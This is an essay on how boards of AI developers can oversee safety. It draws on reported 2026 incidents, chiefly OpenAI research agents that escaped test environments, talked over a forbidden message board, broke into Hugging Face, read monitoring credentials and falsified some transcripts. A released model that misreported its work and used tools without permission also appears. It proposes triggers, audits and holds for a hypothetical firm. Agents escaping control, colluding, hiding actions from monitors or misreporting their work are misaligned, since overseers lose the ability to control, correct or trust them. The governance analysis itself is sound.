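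Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used a new message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for a week. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

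By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of research models. They then found a little-used version that a complete inventory would have listed, and they shut it down on July 29.

Each warning probably looked minor to the people who saw it. In May the team saw odd behavior during training, and in July the responders were dealing with a compromised server. Apparently nobody had the job of connecting the two. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

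### What the safety committee heard

The Safety and Security Committee's involvement first became public on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident and said it was regularly briefing the committee on the company's new controls. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

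All these statements concern the response. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and asked OpenAI to disclose how the company had kept the committee informed. OpenAI's published timeline of key events, which runs from April 20 to July 20, mentions no briefing of directors. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the timeline covers technical events.

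Part-time directors don't need to hear about every strange training run. But if OpenAI's committee didn't hear about the message board, it had no chance to ask which other tests used the same server.

### A page for each model line

Larkfield's safety committee gets a one-page report on each model line every quarter. The reports all use the same measures, so directors can compare a small model with the flagship. Staff who don't work for any model line prepare the reports. The table shows part of one quarter's results, with invented figures.

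| Measure | Flagship | Small model | Coding agent | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, test and internal runs with live monitoring | 98% | 95% | 97% | 61% |
| Attempts by a model to exceed its permissions | 3 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Attackers' success rate within 15 attempts | 1% | 7% | 4% | Not tested |
| Longest wait between a severe alert and a decision | 25 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 31 hours |
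| Safety fixes past their deadline | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Planned safety tests skipped | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A report that covered only the flagship would give Larkfield's directors too favorable a picture, because the small model is easier to attack and the research model is worse on nearly everything that staff measured. The research model's 14 reported attempts are an undercount, because staff monitored only 61% of its runs. If the unmonitored runs were similar, the true number would be about 23. A fall in reported attempts is therefore good news only if the share of runs monitored hasn't fallen too.

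OpenAI's experience shows why board reports should include monitoring coverage. Before the incident, the company had programs reading the chains of thought from many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not from the cybersecurity tests involved. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A report listing those tests as "0% monitored" would have given directors a clear reason to ask why.

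Boards also need to see trends. OpenAI discovered afterward that forbidden messages between agents had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. A quarterly average could hide a rise like that, so Larkfield's pages also include the figure for the worst week.

### A separate report on shared components

Larkfield's committee also gets a report on the base model, the classifiers, the test environment and the monitoring system. For each, the report lists the owner, the model lines that depend on it, recent changes and faults, and when someone last tried to break through its protections.

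OpenAI used the server at the center of its incident for both training and cybersecurity tests. Reports organized by project might have put the May sightings in one document and the June alert in another, while a page about the server would have included both.

The report on shared components must also cover the records that directors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. These were experiments, and the reviewers saw no sign of a large cover-up. But on July 19, agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Larkfield therefore keeps its safety logs on systems that its models can't reach, and the report gives the date this was last tested.

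### Near-misses and overdue fixes

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The crash helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots might not want to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them.

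The sightings in May were a near-miss of this kind. After a near-miss, Larkfield staff have a week to tell every team that uses the affected component. Each quarter, the committee sees the full list of near-misses and which teams have replied.

The committee also gets a list of overdue safety fixes. The list keeps each fix's original deadline even if managers later agree to a new one, so that postponed fixes still count as overdue.

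Staff can also close a problem too soon. OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but agents found another way out within two days. The repairs did not address why agents kept trying. According to Axios, OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by forbidden means. At Larkfield, each entry states the cause that the fix addresses, and someone who did not make the fix must test it before the entry is closed.

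### Triggers with deadlines

A quarterly report would have been too slow for OpenAI's incident, because directors might not have learned until July what staff saw in late May. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's published description sets no deadline for telling the board's committee.

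Larkfield's triggers do. The clock starts when any employee notices the event, even if nobody yet understands it.

| Trigger | Event | Deadline for telling the committee's chair |
|---|---|---|
| A | A model may have harmed people or systems outside Larkfield | 2 hours |
| B | A model gains administrator control of a company system | 4 hours |
| C | A model reaches the internet or another system without permission | 24 hours |
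| D | Agents that should be isolated exchange messages | 24 hours |
| E | Staff let a run continue after a severe alert that they can't show to be false | 24 hours |
| F | Another organization reports an attack by AI agents | 48 hours, including a search of Larkfield's own records |

A second event involving the same shared component within 90 days goes to the whole committee. If the chair is unavailable, staff call another member.

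The next table applies these triggers to what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

| Date | What staff knew | Triggers | Latest date for telling the chair | Time before the break-in began on July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | C, D | May 27 | 45 days |
| June 27 | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using the board, and the test continued | D, E | June 28 | 13 days |
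| July 5 | Someone or something had administrator control of the server | B | July 6 | 5 days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face had reported an attack by an AI agent | F | July 18 | Too late |
| July 20 | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | A | July 20 | Too late |

The chair might not have stopped anything in May, but she would have had time to ask who else used the server. The June alert involved the same server, so it would have gone to the whole committee. Under Larkfield's existing rules, staff would also have needed the committee's approval to restart the tests on July 7. Trigger F would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but a search finished by July 18 might have prevented some of the damage agents did to OpenAI's own systems the next day.

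The triggers do well in this test partly because they draw on the same incident. Anthropic's case is a harder test because nobody noticed its models' April break-ins until the July review. Escalation rules can't make up for missing monitoring, so triggers A and C would not have prompted a call to a director in April. Only trigger F would have helped, by requiring the July review.

Too many alerts would also be a problem. At Larkfield, the chair gets a call only when an attempt to exceed permissions succeeds, and failed attempts go only into the quarterly pages. The four lines in the quarterly table had 24 attempts, or 96 a year at that rate. If one in eight succeeded, the chair would get 12 half-hour calls a year, or six hours in total. If she got a call about every attempt, the calls would take 48 hours a year, and she might start to pay less attention to them.

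### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. Managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks. Specialists in fields such as security and compliance set rules for those managers and monitor what they do. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports to the board.

At Larkfield, the head of each model line owns that line's risks, and the manager of each shared component owns its risks for all the lines that use it. The safety and security teams monitor these risks. Internal auditors check, for example, whether the monitoring figures on the quarterly pages are accurate. The committee's two advisers instead help directors understand the evidence. The White House accord calls for an internal team that does much the same work as internal audit.

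Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2025) that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing, that the risks are hard to assess, and that AI developers don't seem to follow the best practices of other industries. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk. Employees could also report dangers to them.

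Schuett also notes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practices. This last limit is a particular problem at an AI developer, because someone trained to audit accounts may not know what a good model test looks like. Schuett argues by analogy with other industries, and no study shows that internal audit has made an AI developer safer.

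After the 2008 financial crisis and later scandals, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" at banks. It found that banks had blurred responsibilities between the lines, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. Larkfield's safety committee therefore approves the internal auditors' yearly plan and budget, and only the committee can dismiss their head.

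Auditors can do a lot with a small sample if the problem is common. Suppose they pick 30 test runs at random and check whether monitoring was on. If it was off in 10% of all runs, the chance that they find at least one such run is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

If it was off in only 1% of runs, the chance of finding this falls to about 26%, and auditors would need to check about 300 runs to raise it to 95%. OpenAI's gap affected a group of cybersecurity tests, so auditors who looked at even a few of them would probably have found it. A lapse in a single run is much harder to catch by sampling.

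### A risk officer who reports to the board

Evidence from banks suggests that it matters whom the chief risk officer reports to. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied 372 US banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and a higher return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' investment) than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

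The usual signs of good governance, such as having more independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. So an independent board may not help much if all its information comes through the chief executive.

Like Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks' risk controls, this one shows a correlation and can't prove causation. It also measured shareholder returns, and an AI developer could protect its shareholders while putting other people at risk. Still, the two studies support the same conclusion, and the change requires very few resources.

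Larkfield's chief risk officer assigns the risk tiers and signs the quarterly pages. She reports to both the chief executive and the safety committee, and meets the committee without other managers at least once a quarter. The chief executive can't dismiss her or cut her pay without the committee's consent.

### Letting staff warn directors

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new protections followed.

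OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But a channel that ends with executives works badly for complaints about the executives' own schedule. A concern emailed to an executive might never enter the anonymous channel that California requires. Even reports made through that channel may reach directors only once a quarter, a long wait during a training run.

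At Larkfield, any employee or contractor can write to the committee's chair, anonymously or by name. An outside firm runs the mailbox, so managers can't see who uses it. The chair has to reply within five working days, and the committee tells staff each quarter how many reports it received and what it did about them.

A rise in internal reports need not be bad news. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from the largest provider of internal whistleblowing systems and found that companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and paid less in government fines. These companies may have heard about problems while they could still fix them, though well-run companies may also have staff who are more willing to speak up.

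People who leave can be more candid. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 and wrote that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible. Larkfield's chair offers an interview to every member of the safety and security teams who resigns. Some will have personal grievances, so the committee looks for complaints that several people make independently.

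Outsiders also notice problems. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI did. DT Next reports that independent security researchers told OpenAI about flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their warnings. OpenAI says it acted immediately. Larkfield's quarterly report on shared components lists serious warnings from outsiders and how long staff took to answer each one.

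### Outside reviewers

External assurance means having someone outside the company check its safety claims. The most detailed public example so far is the investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine researchers and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps and asked for more, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. The reviewers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

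For a board, the bigger limitation is the review's narrow scope. OpenAI set the review's dates, and the review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers therefore could not say why the warnings in May failed to reach the right people or whether the new controls would work, which are the questions directors would most want an outsider to answer. At Larkfield, the safety committee sets the scope of any outside review after a serious incident.

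Reviewers who are already inside a company could start sooner. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to taking in outside experts to work inside the company as embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might have seen the message board in May. How much this helps directors will depend on whether the evaluators can look at internal research models and take concerns to the board without a manager's permission. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to criticize them.

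Anthropic's scaling policy also requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. In 2025, METR reviewed an early risk report, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with the main conclusion but questioned some of the evidence. Anthropic's trustees also receive the risk reports, so they can compare what managers told them with what the reviewers found. They could then raise any criticism with the directors they elect.

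California's new process for validating AI auditors includes a registry, which may make it easier to find a qualified reviewer and should help developers prepare for the audits that Illinois will require. But a listing will be little evidence of competence unless the state checks that the auditor understands advanced models. Few people outside the developers do, and developers often hire those who do.

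### Auditors who depend on the company

Critics of audits worry that an auditor who wants to be hired again will go easy on the company that pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, shows that this worry is justified. It describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants. For these plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements.

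Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model, and there are few qualified AI auditors to assign at random.

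Refusing payment doesn't entirely remove a reviewer's dependence on the company. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free model use that it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The reviewers acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say these concerns affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

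The other common complaint is that audits become box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that a procedure exists but not whether it works. OpenAI had tested and validated its test environment before the incident. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed this in June, while agents were already using the server as a message board. An audit like that might do harm, because directors would worry less afterward.

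Larkfield hires its outside auditor on these terms:

- The safety committee chooses the auditor and pays a fixed fee from its own budget.
- The auditor does no other paid work for Larkfield, and the committee appoints a new one after five years.
- The auditor tests safeguards directly, including on models that only staff use, and lists anything it could not check.
- The committee gets the draft at the same time as managers do. Managers can ask for redactions, but the auditor states publicly whether any of them matter to its conclusions.

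Larkfield still pays the auditor under this arrangement, so the auditor still partly depends on Larkfield. If several developers paid into a shared fund for audits and a regulator assigned the auditors, the arrangement would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

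## Deciding to release, delay or stop a model line

When a warning reaches the safety committee, its members have to decide whether to stop any of the company's work, how much to stop, and what would allow it to resume. It is better to agree on a procedure for this before a warning arrives. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training or testing over safety concerns, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. Little is publicly known about what directors did in most of these cases.

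### What the committee reads, and when

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer writes a safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the decision-makers, such as the board, receive it. Nuclear power companies already work this way. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the results are good enough, so a director can see which step of the argument looks weak.

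In September 2026, OpenAI described full safety cases for AI training as "an aspirational north star". It thinks matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

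Directors need safety reports as early as managers do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* discusses the company's first such framework, under which an advisory group would send its reports to executives and the board at the same time. Executives made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Sending the reports to both groups at once prevents managers from withholding or softening a bad report before the board sees it.

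Larkfield does the same for top-tier releases. At least ten working days before anyone is due to use the model, the committee and the chief executive receive the same file, which contains:

- the safety case, with the original test results and a list of planned tests that staff skipped
- a report arguing against the release, and the line head's reply
- every change to a shared component since the committee's last approval
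- the conditions the release has to meet

There is no revenue forecast in the file. Larkfield has already set aside money for a 90-day delay, so the committee doesn't need one.

### Someone to argue against release

People who have spent months building a model rarely search hard for reasons to withhold it. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs are meant to correct for this, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

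Individual vetoes make caution easier, because a worried head of safety can use one without persuading anyone else. But everyone who holds a veto is an executive. The guidelines let the board's Safety and Security Committee see the safety case, though the news report doesn't mention directors having a vote.

Critics who are both well informed and independent are hard to find. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the trade-off between a central risk team and specialists who sit with the engineers. Warnings can get filed and forgotten in a central team. Specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the work, but they may find it harder to oppose their own team's launch.

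At Larkfield, the chief risk officer picks an engineer from another model line to review a model. An engineer on the coding agent, for example, already knows the classifiers it shares with the flagship and wants them to work. She might be lenient with colleagues who will review her own model next month, so one of the committee's advisers checks her report, and the committee questions her without any line heads present.

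### Conditions fixed in advance

People can agree on a fair standard more easily before they know whether the model meets it, so Larkfield's committee sets the conditions when staff start planning a release. For the next flagship, the classifiers must catch at least 99% of dangerous requests in a test that the flagship team hasn't seen. Attackers may hijack the model in no more than 2% of tests, and live monitoring must cover every internal run that uses tools. If the flagship stops meeting a condition after the committee has approved it, the approval lapses automatically.

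OpenAI had no such standard ready for Astra, and Not For Private Gain wrote that the company was improvising safeguards. The safeguards may still have been good. In OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But if Astra had tried in 5% of tests, nobody outside the company could have said whether that counted as a pass.

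### Votes, dissent and restarting

Each member of Larkfield's committee votes by name and writes down what evidence would change her vote. The head of safety and the engineer who argued against release can add objections, which managers can't edit.

Putting dissents in writing creates a legal risk. Shareholders of a Delaware company can still demand minutes and board papers, so a frank dissent may turn up in a lawsuit, and directors may prefer to object by phone. Larkfield accepts that risk because the next committee can use a written dissent to decide what to check if something goes wrong.

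Larkfield makes it easier to stop a model than to restart it. Staff on duty can restart a run themselves only if they show that the alarm was false. Lifting a member's 72-hour hold early, or ending a longer one, takes three of the committee's four votes or an override by the full board.

### Four kinds of hold

Holding one release keeps that version from new users, while older versions stay available and training continues. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra in this way and went ahead with GPT-6.1 Sol.

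A hold on a model line stops every version of it, including those in training or already in use. OpenAI took a similar step when it deactivated the unreleased research model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026).

When a company puts a hold on a shared component, none of its model lines can rely on it. Right after that attack, OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then decided separately for each type of work whether it could safely resume.

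A company-wide hold stops the training, testing and use of every model line. OpenAI's pause in late September came closest to this, but it covered only the most capable models.

A hold that is too narrow leaves the danger in place, while one that is too broad can also stop the people trying to fix the problem. In August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems so that this work could restart first.

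### A classifier fault two days before a launch

Suppose the committee has approved Larkfield's plan to launch its new flagship to the public on a Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester finds that the classifiers miss 40% of dangerous requests written in a simple code. That breaks the 99% condition, so the approval lapses.

Stopping the launch doesn't solve the main problem, because the flagship, the small model and the coding agent all have versions in public use that rely on the same classifiers. Suppose users send 200 of these coded requests a day: 120 to the current flagship, 50 to the small model and 30 to the coding agent. Eighty of them get through, and would still get through if Larkfield only delayed the new flagship.

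| Hold on | What it stops | Coded requests still getting through each day | Who decides | What evidence ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release | Thursday's launch | 80 | Nobody, since the approval lapses automatically | The new flagship meets all its conditions with working classifiers |
| The flagship line | The launch and the flagship already in use | 32 | Any committee member for 72 hours, then the committee | The repaired classifiers meet the 99% condition on the flagship |
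| The classifiers | The launch and any use of the faulty classifiers on all three public lines | 0 | Any committee member for 72 hours, then the committee | The repaired classifiers meet the 99% condition on each line |
| The whole company | All of the above, plus the research model, training and most testing | 0 | Any committee member for 72 hours, then the committee, with a full board meeting that week | Staff know the cause and have ruled it out in every other system |

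The chair orders a hold on the classifiers at noon on Tuesday. Simply switching them off would make things worse, so the three public lines go back to an older version that catches coded requests but also blocks many harmless ones. The research model doesn't use the classifiers and keeps running.

On Wednesday the head of the flagship line proposes launching on time with the older classifiers. They meet the 99% condition on the current flagship, but nobody has tested them on the new one. On Thursday morning, one committee member votes for the proposal because the older classifiers already protect a model that is nearly as capable. The other three vote against it and extend the hold.

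By Friday the classifier team has a repair. Testers who didn't work on it try 300 new coded requests on each line. They find four misses on the coding agent, a rate of 1.3%, and none on the flagship or the small model. If a line's true miss rate were 1%, testers would have only about a 5% chance of finding no misses in 300 tries. The committee lifts the hold for the flagship and the small model and keeps the agent on the older version. These tests cover only the codes the testers thought of, so staff keep looking for others.

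The new flagship launches the following Tuesday, five days late. With revenue of $40 million a month, the delay puts off about $6.7 million, and Larkfield pays about $1.7 million for computing it can't cancel. That is well within its reserve.

A company-wide hold would have made sense if staff had found that a model had tampered with the classifiers. Staff could no longer have trusted the monitoring system or the test results, because models might have altered those too.

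### What OpenAI's committee has done

In November 2025, Zico Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee he chairs had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He partly answered the question on May 12, 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee's questions or requests for more data before a final review had also delayed a model. He also said nobody had pushed back.

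This is the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI developer has slowed releases. It also suggests the committee conducts a final review of at least some models. But the published excerpts don't specify which models it delayed, when or for how long. Two formal requests might mean managers fixed most problems before the committee had to insist, or that most releases never reached it.

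### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's August 18 announcement described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, when, according to the company, the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments stayed on hold after that.

OpenAI was already briefing the safety committee on its new controls in July, but those briefings don't show whether the directors later ordered the training pause, approved it or just heard about it. Neither the August 18 post nor the September 1 post mentions the committee.

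In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. The new requirements had evidently not caught the error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1.

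On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. It is not publicly known whether the board had any role in the September pause or the decision to end it.

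### One GPT-6.1 model held back

A day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

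The company said this case was separate from that of the models whose training it had paused. It hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions. Since GPT-6.1 Sol went ahead, a safety committee would want to know whether Sol shared that base model or any of the training that might have caused the problem.

The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a model that does poorly in the company's own tests. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable one. Altman called the decision a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users, and few customers would pay for an agent that misreports its own work.

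It is also not publicly known whether the safety committee played any part in this decision. OpenAI wrote in November that its advisory group "may" review such determinations and that the committee may oversee them, so it is unclear which ones directors see.

### Anthropic's pauses and split release

On August 31, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Such a pause can affect several model lines at once.

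Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company can use a split like this to give trusted users a model that would be too risky to release to everyone. OpenAI similarly released Astra but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

A board should treat Mythos and Fable as separate releases, because Fable, the public version, depends much more on its safeguards. If Fable's classifiers failed, ordinary users would have access to something close to Mythos.

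The table sets out what is publicly known about directors' part in the year's decisions. They may have done more in private.

| Decision | What it covered | Documented board role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays models, before May 2026 | Individual releases | The committee formally requested two delays |
| OpenAI restricts research runs in July | A shared component | OpenAI briefed the committee |
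| OpenAI pauses training in August | Training on several lines | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | The most capable models | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | None known |
| Anthropic pauses outside evaluations and training environments | Shared components | None known |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One model with two sets of safeguards | None known |

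### Are boards too slow or too remote?

Many of these decisions couldn't have waited for a board meeting. OpenAI's staff have only 30 minutes to deal with the most serious alerts. After the Hugging Face attack, they had to judge one research workload after another, and involving part-time directors would mostly have delayed them. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee's original job as advising on critical decisions when models reach a new level of capability, which is much slower work.

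Directors may also know too little, and so might stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Tasha McCauley was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. In video testimony that Musk's lawyers used at the trial, she said the old board had not been confident it was informed enough to make decisions, according to Courthouse News.

The usual view is that directors should set the conditions for releasing, delaying or stopping a model line, decide on exceptions, and leave the rest to staff. In a Governance Intelligence article, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, points out that people, not the AI, decided to switch off safeguards before the Hugging Face incident. The article argues that boards should take an interest in who authorizes such decisions.

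On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a cybersecurity test could continue even though agents were using an unapproved message board. No director could have judged that alert better than they did, but a board could have decided months earlier that any test with reduced safeguards must stop if agents that should be isolated start exchanging messages. Under that rule, staff would have needed permission to continue the test, rather than a reason to stop it.

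Speed matters less for launches, because a company usually plans them weeks ahead and can nearly always wait ten working days.

Conditions only cover dangers that somebody foresaw, and they go out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was 17 months old when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September. Exceptions can also become routine. Each exception at Larkfield needs three of the committee's four votes and expires after 30 days. If staff ask for the same exception three times in a year, the committee has to change the condition or stop granting the exception.

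### Pressure from rivals

Anthropic promised in its first scaling policy, in 2023, to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development, and the public may be no safer.

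OpenAI has allowed itself similar flexibility since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, although it says it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The argument that a rival already sells a similar model is stronger for some dangers than for others. If the rival's model gives criminals as much help with hacking as Larkfield's new flagship would, withholding the flagship may prevent little crime, because criminals can use the rival's model. But if Larkfield's agents might escape from a test and attack a hospital, the rival's launch doesn't reduce that danger, and Larkfield would be adding a second risk to the one the rival created.

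It is hard to tell which company is ahead, and the people who measure the lead may be the ones who would lose money from a pause. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic had a clear edge with Opus 5.5. He suggested that the company hold back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. A board could adopt a conditional hold like this in advance. Rivals would know that the company would resume releases if they sped up, which gives them some reason not to.

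Anthropic had dropped the pledge but still paused some of its work in August. But that pause lasted only weeks, and a company that expects to fall behind for a year would be under much more pressure not to pause.

Common rules would reduce that pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with the help of AI, describes the company's proposal to require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal did not set the levels or explain how a developer would pass the check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

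Until such rules exist, Larkfield's managers can cite a rival's model only if it is already on sale, Larkfield's staff have tested it, and users could create the same danger just as easily with it. The full board then makes the decision and publishes its reasons. Managers can't cite a rival's model when the danger is inside Larkfield's own systems, such as a faulty test environment or an agent that nobody is monitoring.

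## Checking whether the oversight works

A safety committee's charter lists its powers but doesn't show whether the members use them. Since 2024, OpenAI's committee has had the power to delay releases, but the public learned that it had formally asked for delays only because its chair testified in a lawsuit. Nothing comparable is publicly known about Anthropic's committee.

### Six tests

A regulator, investor, journalist or new director can compare a committee's authority on paper with evidence of its use.

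| Test | Authority on paper | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | A power to stop a release, a training run or internal use | Dated decisions, with the reason for each hold and the results that ended it |
| Changes | A right to require safeguards | The plan managers first submitted, beside what they released |
| Speed | A rule for reporting incidents | The time from an employee first noticing each incident to a director hearing of it |
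| Staff access | A right to question employees | A list of meetings without managers, and what the committee did afterward |
| Drills | An emergency plan | Results of drills that the people on duty didn't expect |
| Coverage | A mandate over every model | The last date on which the committee examined each line and shared component |

To judge how quickly incidents reach the committee chair, the assessor should ask for a full list of the times, because an average or median can mislead. Suppose nine incidents reach Larkfield's chair in two hours each and a tenth takes 40 days. The average is about four days, which isn't close to any of the actual times, and the median of two hours hides the 40-day delay.

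OpenAI's list would be long. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the state attorney general's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. A regulator could ask when staff noticed each incident and when a director heard about it. For the Hugging Face incident, the gap between the two may have been as long as eight weeks.

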